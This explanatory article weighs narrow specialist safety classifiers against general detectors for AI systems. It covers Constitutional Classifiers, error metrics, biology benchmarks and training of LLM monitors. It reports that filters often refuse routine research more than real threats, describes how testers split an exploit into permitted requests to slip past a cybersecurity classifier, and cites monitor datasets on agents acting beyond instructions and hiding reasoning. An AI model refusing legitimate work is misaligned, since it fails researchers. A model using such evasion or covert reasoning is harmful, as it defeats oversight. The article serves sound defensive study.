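# Should AI safety classifiers be narrow specialists or general detectors?

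## What safety classifiers do and how they are measured

A safety classifier is a model that scores an AI system's input, output or conversation for harm, so that the operator can block it, reroute it or have a person review it. AI developers run classifiers alongside their chatbots and coding agents because the main model is trained to decline dangerous requests but does not always do so. The classifier is usually a separate, much smaller model. When it checks live conversations or actions, including for signs that the AI system itself is acting harmfully, people tend to call it a monitor.

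Developers of a safety classifier have to decide how much it should cover. A specialist handles one threat, such as help with biological weapons, while a general detector handles many kinds of harm, ideally including ones it wasn't trained on. Developers have shipped both, and the argument over which works better is hard to follow without some agreement on what these systems do, what "narrow" means and how to count their mistakes.

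### From a message to a consequence

Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic has published a fair amount about its classifiers. They check every request, and according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they cover everything the model takes in: the user's message, files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected apps. So text the user never typed can trigger a block.

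Classifiers differ in which part of an exchange they score. An input classifier scores the prompt, and an output classifier scores the answer, often while the model is still producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring the answer, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time, using the prompt as context. This helps because some answers look harmless without the prompt.

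A safety classifier normally outputs a number. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) ask a language model a yes-or-no question about a transcript, have it answer 1 or 0, and use the probability of a 1 as the score. In another version, the model reasons first and then gives a score from 0 to 100.

The operator decides what happens when a classifier flags something. On Fable 5, a weaker Claude model normally answers a flagged request, and the user sees a notice. If the user has turned off model switching, the conversation pauses and the user can edit the message. If a classifier flags something partway through an answer, the answer stops there. Other operators queue flagged items for human reviewers or use the classifier to label content afterward.

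How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends partly on what happens after a flag. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers sent requests to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions, including some harmless requests. That rate would be hard to accept if every flag led to a refusal or a wait for a human reviewer. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same logic in a two-stage system. Their first classifier, which takes little compute, can flag about 10% of traffic because a flag only triggers a check by a more accurate classifier.

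Users do not always know that a classifier has fired. Anthropic at first kept one of Fable 5's safeguards invisible, but reversed that decision within days. Its statement, reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas developers can target an invisible one more narrowly and get very few false alarms. Anthropic called its original choice the wrong tradeoff.

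### The main ways to build one

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, usually by category. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is the best-known early example. Meta trained it on several harm criteria at once, and Martin and Roger note that it also worked on criteria it had not been trained on.

A fine-tuned single-task classifier also starts from a language model, but its further training covers only one task. The usual reference is *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content, used a language model to generate examples from it, and trained the classifier on those examples. Including the harmless kinds improved robustness against attacks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless questions more reliably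 can be stricter with everything else.

A policy-prompted classifier applies a rule that the operator writes at the time of use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights anyone can download, takes a written policy and a piece of text, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and gives a verdict. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for harms that are still evolving, for nuanced subjects, and for operators with too few examples to train a good classifier on each risk, provided that speed is not the priority. Some guard models also accept category descriptions in their prompts, so the two types overlap.

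A probe is a small classifier that works on a language model's internal activity instead of its text. As the main model processes each token, its layers produce activations, which are long lists of numbers. A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi + b)$$

where $\psi$ is the list of activations at the current token, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that training has fixed, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The main model has already done nearly all the work, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. One freak token could set it off, however, and Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the values over a sliding window of tokens during training, before the squeeze. On a fixed set of attacks their probes did about as well as small fine-tuned classifiers.

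Any of these designs can be narrow or general. A probe can cover one threat or twenty, and a policy-prompted classifier covers whatever its policy covers.

### Three senses of "narrow"

People who argue for narrow detectors can mean quite different things by the word.

A detector can be narrow in the harms it covers. Fable 5 launched with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers). This separation lets Anthropic remove safeguards selectively. Anthropic gives vetted security organisations a version without the cybersecurity safeguards, and planned one for biomedical researchers that drops the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones.

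A detector can be narrow because it targets only one attack method, as a face-recognition detector would if it caught only silicone masks. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way of prompting it past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained an improved classifier to target that behaviour, and it blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

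A classifier can also be narrow by setting, meaning it covers one product, audience, language or input format. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies that adapt gpt-oss-safeguard to products for teenagers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) measured false alarms separately for two input formats, short prompts and multi-turn conversations, which makes sense if a probe can do well on one and badly on the other.

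A classifier can be narrow in one of the three senses and general in another. Fable 5's biology classifier is narrow by harm but general by method and setting, since Anthropic wants it to hold against any method of disguise and runs it across the company's products on whatever the model takes in. By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard is designed to apply a policy on any harm, but its breadth across languages is still an assumption. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives results in 14 languages only for ordinary chat, and cautions that they do not directly assess classification against a policy.

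A specialist classifier can cover a small topic but block a large share of it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, though most came from people with no interest in weapons. A detector's coverage can also differ from its label. Martin and Roger trained a model on cyberattack examples, with a prompt that asked only about cyberattacks, and found that it began to flag chemical harms and misinformation too. They call this overflowing, and attribute it to the model inferring a broader rule from its training data than the prompt specified. Further training on general instructions largely stopped it.

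### Why biometrics is a useful comparison

Much of the best evidence on specialists and general detectors comes from biometrics, the recognition of people by face, fingerprint or iris. A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a biometric sensor with a fake or a disguise, and presentation attack detection (PAD) is the software or hardware that distinguishes these attacks from genuine users. University of Reading's *Spotting the Impostor* distinguishes impostors, who try to pass as someone else and may use a printed photo or silicone mask, from concealers, who try to avoid recognition and may wear heavy makeup. PAD systems look for the flat texture of paper, small involuntary movements such as blinking, or depth that a screen lacks. They cannot stop an attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video straight into the software.

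PAD closely resembles AI safety in several ways. Attacks are rare in both. Nearly everyone at an automated border gate is who they claim to be, just as nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about viruses has an ordinary reason. The few attackers are motivated, and their options are open-ended. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the international standard for testing PAD, notes that tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint could easily be defined from current materials, and that error rates measured on one set of fakes may not apply to another. Chatbot safeguards face a similar problem because people invent new ways around them. Biometrics also has a longer record of testing by outsiders, including a large trial of face PAD by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

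The main difference is that a spoof, such as a photo held up to a camera, is a physical fact, while "harmful output" depends on a written rule. A question about growing a pathogen might come from a vaccine laboratory, and whether a classifier should flag it depends on what the rule allows. Anthropic has changed its rules more than once. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier to exempt benign uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%. For Fable 5.1, its successor, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, in part because the company now allows users to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Some of that gain came from better detection and some from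 a new definition of an error, and the published figure does not separate the two. A text classifier's error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of the rule was used to measure it.

Biometrics has some of this problem too. NIST's trial counted ordinary protective face masks among the disguises to detect, although most people who wear them aren't trying to deceive anyone. But observers can at least agree on whether someone is wearing a mask.

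Safety classifiers also differ from spoof detectors in ways that make attacks harder to stop but testing easier. A spoof detector can look for depth or a pulse, which a paper photo lacks, but text has no physical signs to check. Attackers can copy a working prompt with almost no effort, whereas somebody has to make each silicone mask. Researchers can, however, replay a stored set of prompts through a new classifier in minutes. ISO/IEC considers automated testing often impossible for PAD, because many systems rely on extra sensors whose signals testers cannot easily record and play back.

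### Counting the mistakes

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of attacks or harmful items that it passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. Biometric standards call them APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) and BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate). Both depend on the threshold, the score at or above which the detector flags an item. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, the write-up of the NIST trial, give the formulas for a threshold $T$:

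$$\text{BPCER}(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(b_i-T) \qquad \text{APCER}(T)=1-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}H(p_i-T)$$

Here $b_i$ are the scores of the $N$ legitimate items, $p_i$ are the scores of the $P$ attacks, and $H$ is 1 when the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a biology classifier scores ten messages from 0 to 1. Five are harmful, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35. Five are harmless, with scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. No threshold separates the two groups, so the operator has to choose which mistakes to make.

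| Threshold | Miss rate (APCER) | False-alarm rate (BPCER) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.83 |

Suppose the three top-scoring harmful messages ask their question outright and the other two wrap it in a role-play. At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier catches every plain request but misses one of the two role-plays, a difference that isn't visible in the overall miss rate of 20%. To avoid this problem, ISO/IEC defines APCER separately for each "species" of attack, meaning attacks made by the same method. For attackers with a given level of skill and resources, the standard's summary figure is the miss rate for the most successful species, not an average across species.

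The best threshold depends on which kind of error is worse. Ngan and colleagues contrast border gates, where operators limit false alarms because queues are expensive and fraud is rare, with access to bank accounts, where operators limit misses. Ngan and colleagues therefore report each algorithm's miss rate at a 1% false-alarm rate and its false-alarm rate at a 1% miss rate.

AI developers mostly work like the border gate, but with much tighter limits. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. These flag rates include correct flags as well as false alarms, but they are close to the false-alarm rate when harmful requests are rare.

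The miss rate is harder to measure because nobody knows how many harmful requests went undetected. Cunningham and colleagues instead asked people to attack the system and counted the serious vulnerabilities they found. The attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older pair of input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The rate roughly halved, but two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate a rate reliably.

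AUROC and F1 are common summary measures in the literature. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example above, the harmful message scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean, at one chosen threshold, of the share of flagged items that are harmful and the share of harmful items that the detector flags.

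AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but it gives weight to thresholds that no operator would use. For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger therefore use a variant that counts only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the low end. Cunningham and colleagues' system ran on live traffic with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which is below that range.

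## The case for narrow specialists

Specialists are most practical for harms that can be defined precisely. An international treaty lists the chemicals that matter most for chemical weapons, and a chemist can write down the steps between buying the ingredients and releasing the product. Nobody can write a comparable list for harm in general. With a precise definition, a developer can use a language model to generate as many harmful and harmless training examples as they want, including borderline cases. A classifier trained on thousands of these examples should distinguish a chemistry student from a poisoner better than one whose training data also had to cover insults, fraud and self-harm. A single broad model also risks task interference, which is a loss of accuracy from learning several conflicting decision rules at once.

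A specialist also has its own threshold. Missing a request for help with a nerve agent could lead to thousands of deaths, while missing an insult does very little harm, so an operator should accept far more false alarms on nerve agents than on insults. A single harm score with one threshold doesn't allow that. A general detector could, if it gave a separate score for each kind of harm and the operator set a threshold for each, so this is an argument against using a single score rather than against general detectors.

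Developers also have limited expert time and limited money for testing, and advocates of specialists would spend both on the gravest threats. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who introduced Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic in 2025, give a reason why the effort could pay off especially well for weapons. An amateur can't check a model's answers, so they need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of a long project. In the paper's simplified model, every step must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. On a generous estimate, the best attacker in their tests would get full answers to 60% of questions and partial answers to the rest, which gives a success rate per step of

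$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% ($0.95^{50}$) to about 2 in a million ($0.77^{50}$). Would-be bombers would probably do better than that, because real steps aren't independent, as the researchers acknowledge, and someone who fails at a step can ask again.

Even so, the arithmetic explains why an imperfect classifier can be quite effective against a long project. That reasoning doesn't apply to harms that take only one message, such as a threat or a scam email.

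### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The method begins with the written constitution. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden side covers ways around export controls and suppliers' checks, as well as acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any "Schedule 1" chemical, the most restricted group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The permitted side is much longer and includes common medicines, school chemistry, fireworks, water purification and very basic information about chemical weapons.

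A "helpful-only" model, which was not trained to refuse, then writes queries across all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards), sometimes several at once. They also have a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, they add a large pool of ordinary harmless queries from contractors, not from users' conversations.

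Two classifiers learn from this data, one for inputs and one for outputs. The input classifier's training includes prompts meant to set up a code between the user and the model, because the output classifier might miss a harmful answer written in code.

The output classifier runs while the answer is still appearing, so it has to predict from the opening part whether the whole answer will be harmful. Training minimises

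$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T'}$ is the first $T'$ tokens of an answer that is $T$ tokens long, and $y$ is 1 if the full answer is harmful. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ penalises a wrong prediction at each token. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, added with weight $\lambda$ as a stabiliser. Training gradually replaces the prediction at each token with the highest prediction so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where one score above the threshold permanently ends the answer. In 1.17% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts checked, the classifier stopped the answer only after harmful information had already come out.

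The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, with one threshold for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a set of WildChat conversations.

The resulting system, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used disguises not in the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also tried prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself to act as the classifier, with and without worked examples. The specialists, which they built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more attacks than any of the prompted versions, with fewer extra refusals and at lower cost.

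That comparison is good evidence for training a classifier on its task, and Martin and Roger also attribute better robustness to specialised fine-tuning. The comparison is weaker evidence for making the classifier narrow, because the prompted versions had no fine-tuning. A general detector with equally good training might have closed much of the gap.

The paper's best-known result, from human attackers, belongs to an earlier prototype with a wider rule. Anthropic invited 405 people to break it, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours on it. The three versions are easy to mix up:

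| Version | What the rule covers | Effect on real traffic | Result against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | Refused about 44% | No report answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model |
| Improved | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more refusals | Blocked over 95% of unfamiliar automated attacks |
| Improved | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% false alarms | Let through fewer replayed attacks than the prototype |

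No company could sell a chatbot that refused 44% of its users' requests, so the prototype only shows what a classifier can stop when false alarms hardly matter. The two improved versions are better evidence about breadth because they were trained the same way, and the one with the wider rule had over four times as many false alarms. This fits the case for specialists, but the researchers didn't design the two versions as a comparison, and the rules may differ in more than breadth.

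A low average rate of false alarms can also hide a high rate for one group. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Most users never ask about a specialist classifier's subject, so its false alarms fall mainly on people who work in that field.

### Which threats get their own classifier

Anthropic has kept its dedicated classifiers to a few domains. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) still names cybersecurity and biology, each with its own verification programme for organisations that need fewer restrictions.

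According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the previous version, the company treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with a basic science degree who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It therefore runs classifiers in real time, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and controls who can get an exemption. Anthropic judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but it still applied expanded restrictions on dual-use biology, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications.

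The cybersecurity safeguard is another two-stage system, in which a probe passes anything related to cybersecurity to a trained language model. Anthropic started that model's training data with real examples of forbidden exchanges, then added the kinds of jailbreak that worried it most, and then attacks from automated red-teamers, which are models that try to break the safeguard. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which an AI acts as an agent, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

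The rule for this classifier is much more specific than "cybersecurity". Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software is distributed. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to patch known flaws and respond to intrusions. The distinction between source code and compiled programs is a good example of what specialists are for, because a rule about harm in general probably wouldn't make it.

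Anthropic reports that the Fable 5.1 classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cybersecurity requests, so the test is now too easy to show what they miss. They block less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than those on Claude Opus 5, which has weaker cyber capabilities. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for the stronger model. It also hired outside testers. One, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Another, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

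OpenAI has a dedicated classifier for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast model first checks only whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a classifier that uses more compute examines it. Google DeepMind's published work on probes for Gemini focuses on another domain, requests for help with cyberattacks.

Outsiders can't easily compare these systems because each company tests against its own rule and examples. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models on biology prompts, notes that developers make competing claims about fewer false refusals in science without a shared body of evidence.

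### A test of general guard models on biology

If specialists are necessary, general guard models should do badly on a hard specialist subject. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests this on six guard models that anyone can download. LatchBio makes software for biologists, who lose out when a classifier refuses routine work, and it helped write the benchmark that the tasks come from.

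The test has 73 tasks, of which 33 conceal a biological threat and 40 are legitimate research. In one threat task, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is a toxin. In a matching legitimate task, the user asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, the kind of work that leads to an antivenom. LatchBio pasted the data files into the prompt, ran each guard three times on every task and took the majority verdict.

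| Guard model | Threats caught | Routine research refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 24% | Over 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

In LatchBio's test, the best performer, Llama Guard 4, got 58% of the 73 tasks right. That is barely better than having no guard, since a system that never flagged anything would score 55% by getting all 40 routine tasks right. LatchBio's headline figure for Nemotron is about 28%, but this doesn't fit its other numbers, which have Nemotron catching 9% of the threats and accepting 88% of the routine work. That works out to about 52% of the tasks.

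The labels that came with the verdicts look even worse. Llama Guard 4 applied its category that includes biological weapons to legitimate research 34 times and to real threats 3 times. It labeled most of the threats it caught "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the prompts contained scripts or sequence files. Shieldstral, a policy-prompted classifier from Mistral, on average gave routine tasks higher danger scores than threats. Its AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance.

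The test is open to the criticism that most of these guards weren't built for this job. LatchBio concedes that the tasks are unlike the training data of some of them, and that only Llama Guard 4 explicitly lists biological weapons among its categories. But it argues that a safety classifier should be able to handle biological weapons because they are a central concern for many AI developers. The criticism also doesn't apply to Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, which both received a written biosecurity policy for the test and still did badly. In 84% of gpt-oss-safeguard's attempts at the threat tasks, its reasoning ended with the conclusion that the request was benign.

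The test didn't include a specialist, which is the bigger problem for the specialists' argument. The closest evidence comes from the original benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which gave 107 tasks to commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. These models run behind their developers' own filters. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusals ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on concealed threats. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than threats. Most refusals came from the filters. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

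Systems that refused more threats also generally refused more legitimate research (the two refusal rates had a correlation of r = 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology.

Some of this comes from the benchmark's design, which deliberately combines threats free of alarming words with routine tasks full of them. Any detector that relies on wording will therefore rate the routine tasks as more dangerous than the threats. The benchmark also doesn't describe the routine tasks as perfectly safe, and a cautious developer might refuse some of them on purpose. The tests came before Anthropic's August revision of its biology rules and didn't include Fable 5. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a narrow remit is enough. A classifier trained only on biological weapons can still miss a toxin in a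 sequence file if its training examples were all conversations.

### Gaps, unlisted harms and upkeep

Specialists can leave gaps between them. For example, the chemical-weapons constitution's list of content to *pass* includes making a bomb, writing ransomware and planning a school shooting. Sharma and colleagues included these so that the classifier would learn to react to chemical weapons and not to anything that sounds dangerous. This makes sense for one detector, but something else then has to catch the other threats. Requests that span two subjects can also slip through. Given a plan to hack a chemical plant and release a toxic gas, a cybersecurity classifier could treat it as ordinary chemistry, and a chemistry classifier could treat it as outside its subject.

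Defenders of specialists reply that the main model's training covers everything else. In Anthropic's tests of clearly harmful requests across 16 policy areas, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.7% of the time without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), down from 96.9% for Fable 5. Responses about illegal drugs accounted for most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5, another recent model. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, Fable 5.1's figure rose to 99.5%. These tests left out the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic runs in production, so they don't measure how many harmful responses reach users. They suggest that the main model's training provides decent protection but that this protection can get worse from one release to the next, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone for weapons.

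A precise rule can also have gaps inside its own subject. Trajectory Labs, another of Anthropic's outside testers, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. But in ten sessions, its testers split the job into requests that the rule permits, such as writing a fix or explaining a type of flaw, so the classifier had no forbidden request to catch. In four of those sessions they got a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results by themselves.

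The objection about unlisted harms is harder to answer, because a constitution covers only what its writers thought of. Sharma and colleagues stress that they can edit the text and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand, which let them respond quickly to weaknesses during development. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and if the harm is catastrophic, even one case may be unacceptable. The objection is weaker for chemical weapons, which governments have been listing for decades, than for cybersecurity, where new techniques appear all the time, or for misbehaviour by AI systems, with which people have only a few years' experience.

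Fable's safeguards are an example of the upkeep involved. In the three months after Anthropic launched the model, it revised them for one jailbreak, for biology and for cybersecurity. The jailbreak had prompted US export controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the looser biology rules still barred dual-use work in virology and toxicology. Each revision required subject experts, new training data and more testing.

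The extra compute used to be a serious objection as well. In 2025, one pair of classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, so five separate pairs would have more than doubled it. Cunningham and colleagues have since found that lightweight probes remove most of that overhead. Biologists and security experts still have to write the rules and check the results, which is probably why developers have so few specialist classifiers.

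## The case for general detectors

A developer with specialist classifiers for two or three threats still needs a way to catch all the others, which nobody can fully list in advance. People keep finding new ways to misuse AI systems, and each new capability, such as sending email or editing files, brings harms that nobody had reason to list before.

The rules also vary between operators. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that sending a document or changing a record can be fine in one application and forbidden in another. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) gives the examples of a human-resources chatbot that must block hiring discrimination and a financial adviser that must include the disclaimers regulators require. A specialist for each of these rules would need its own labelled examples, and there are hardly any for a new threat.

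OpenAI explains that a conventional classifier has to infer the rule it enforces from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule means retraining the classifier. A model that can read and apply a written rule needs only the new text. When OpenAI launches a product, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the real risks. An internal model called Safety Reasoner applies these policies. By October 2025, safety reasoning had taken up as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

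This is a strong argument for general detectors if the model applies the rule it reads. Most of the evidence on that is recent, and it's mixed.

### From fixed categories to written policies

Before Llama Guard, the usual moderation tools scored text against categories that the operator couldn't change. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) instead put the categories in the model's prompt. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, fine-tuned on part of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. Its prompt listed six categories, such as violence and self-harm, and described each. An operator could change what the model looked for by rewriting the list.

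The researchers tried this on a dataset that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each. OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.856. Llama Guard's top score was impressive for 2023, but it scored nearly as high with its original categories, so the result probably owes more to the overlap between the two companies' categories than to the model's ability to follow new ones.

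The next big change was to have the classifier reason about the policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments under a given policy, and in October 2025 released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable version of the same approach. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test that gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it came from, 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. So training a model to apply policies helps a lot, but even the best of these models got nearly half the items wrong on this strict measure.

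IBM's Granite Guardian models also offer this flexibility, which IBM markets as "bring your own criteria", alongside built-in checks for things like profanity and jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's March 2026 policies for teenagers use text alone to redirect gpt-oss-safeguard towards six subjects, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. A policy-prompted classifier therefore reduces labelling, but somebody still has to turn a safety goal into precise rules, and OpenAI notes that even experienced teams often struggle to do this.

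The newest versions are also much faster, and slowness was one of OpenAI's two stated reservations about gpt-oss-safeguard. Li and colleagues trained a model to do most of its reasoning in ten internal steps instead of written text. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on their main benchmarks and ran about 11 times as fast as a similar-sized model that reasons in writing. *Jev-Guard* (October 2026) describes a guard that first picks the relevant policy from an editable tree and then judges the content against it. The guard reached 93.7% accuracy and took about a quarter of a second for both steps.

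### How well models follow a new policy

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is one of the hardest tests of policy-following so far. It includes three policies written for each of 1,000 conversations, and models must name every rule that the conversation broke.

The easiest policies contain about 16 rules that a model can check separately. One rule requires a chatbot to say that its guidance on using a named person's social-media posts isn't legal advice. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions. For example, one exception waives that rule when the user is under deadline pressure, but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling the data until a lawyer approves. The hardest level has a similar structure but uses invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on its existing assumptions about safety.

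The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model named exactly the right set of rules.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models would work as filters. A typical conversation in the test breaks about six rules, and a model that finds five of them gets no credit, even though five would be enough for any operator to block the conversation. The last two rows are more informative. When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, along with the parts of the policy that bear on it, its score with exceptions rose from 2% to 42%. This suggests the model can apply a single rule fairly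 well but can't work out how thirty rules fit together. An operator could check each rule separately, but would have to run the model about thirty times per conversation.

Models often erred by matching key words regardless of who said them or whether the sentence denied them. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes classified a claim that the chatbot had only quoted or rejected as the chatbot's own view. Wintermute and colleagues suspected that the commercial biology filters relied on wording in much the same way, so the problem isn't unique to general detectors.

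### Training on one harm, testing on another

A policy-prompted model doesn't have to rely on reading skill alone. A developer can also train it on harms for which examples are plentiful and hope that it gets better at the others. Martin and Roger tested how far this works, mainly with a view to building better monitors for AI agents. They used Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, in versions with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters, and five datasets:

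| Dataset | Size | What the classifier has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Is the user seeking help with chemical weapons? |
| Cyber harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Is the user seeking help with hacking, fraud or similar harms? |
| ControlArena | 4,000 records of AI agents at work | Did the agent do something dangerous that nobody asked for? |
| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 pieces of model reasoning | Is the model secretly solving a maths problem while it answers a biology question? |
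| IMDB | 25,000 film reviews | Is the review positive? |

The training is simple. It uses the format in which the model answers with a single 1 or 0, and it adjusts the model based only on that token, without any explanation of why an answer is right.

For the main test, the researchers held out two of the four ControlArena settings. They compared an untrained model, a model trained on agent records from the other two settings, and a model trained only on cyber harm. If $A$ stands for each model's AUROC on the held-out records, the result was

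$$\frac{A_{\text{cyber}} - A_{\text{untrained}}}{A_{\text{agent}} - A_{\text{untrained}}} = 0.75$$

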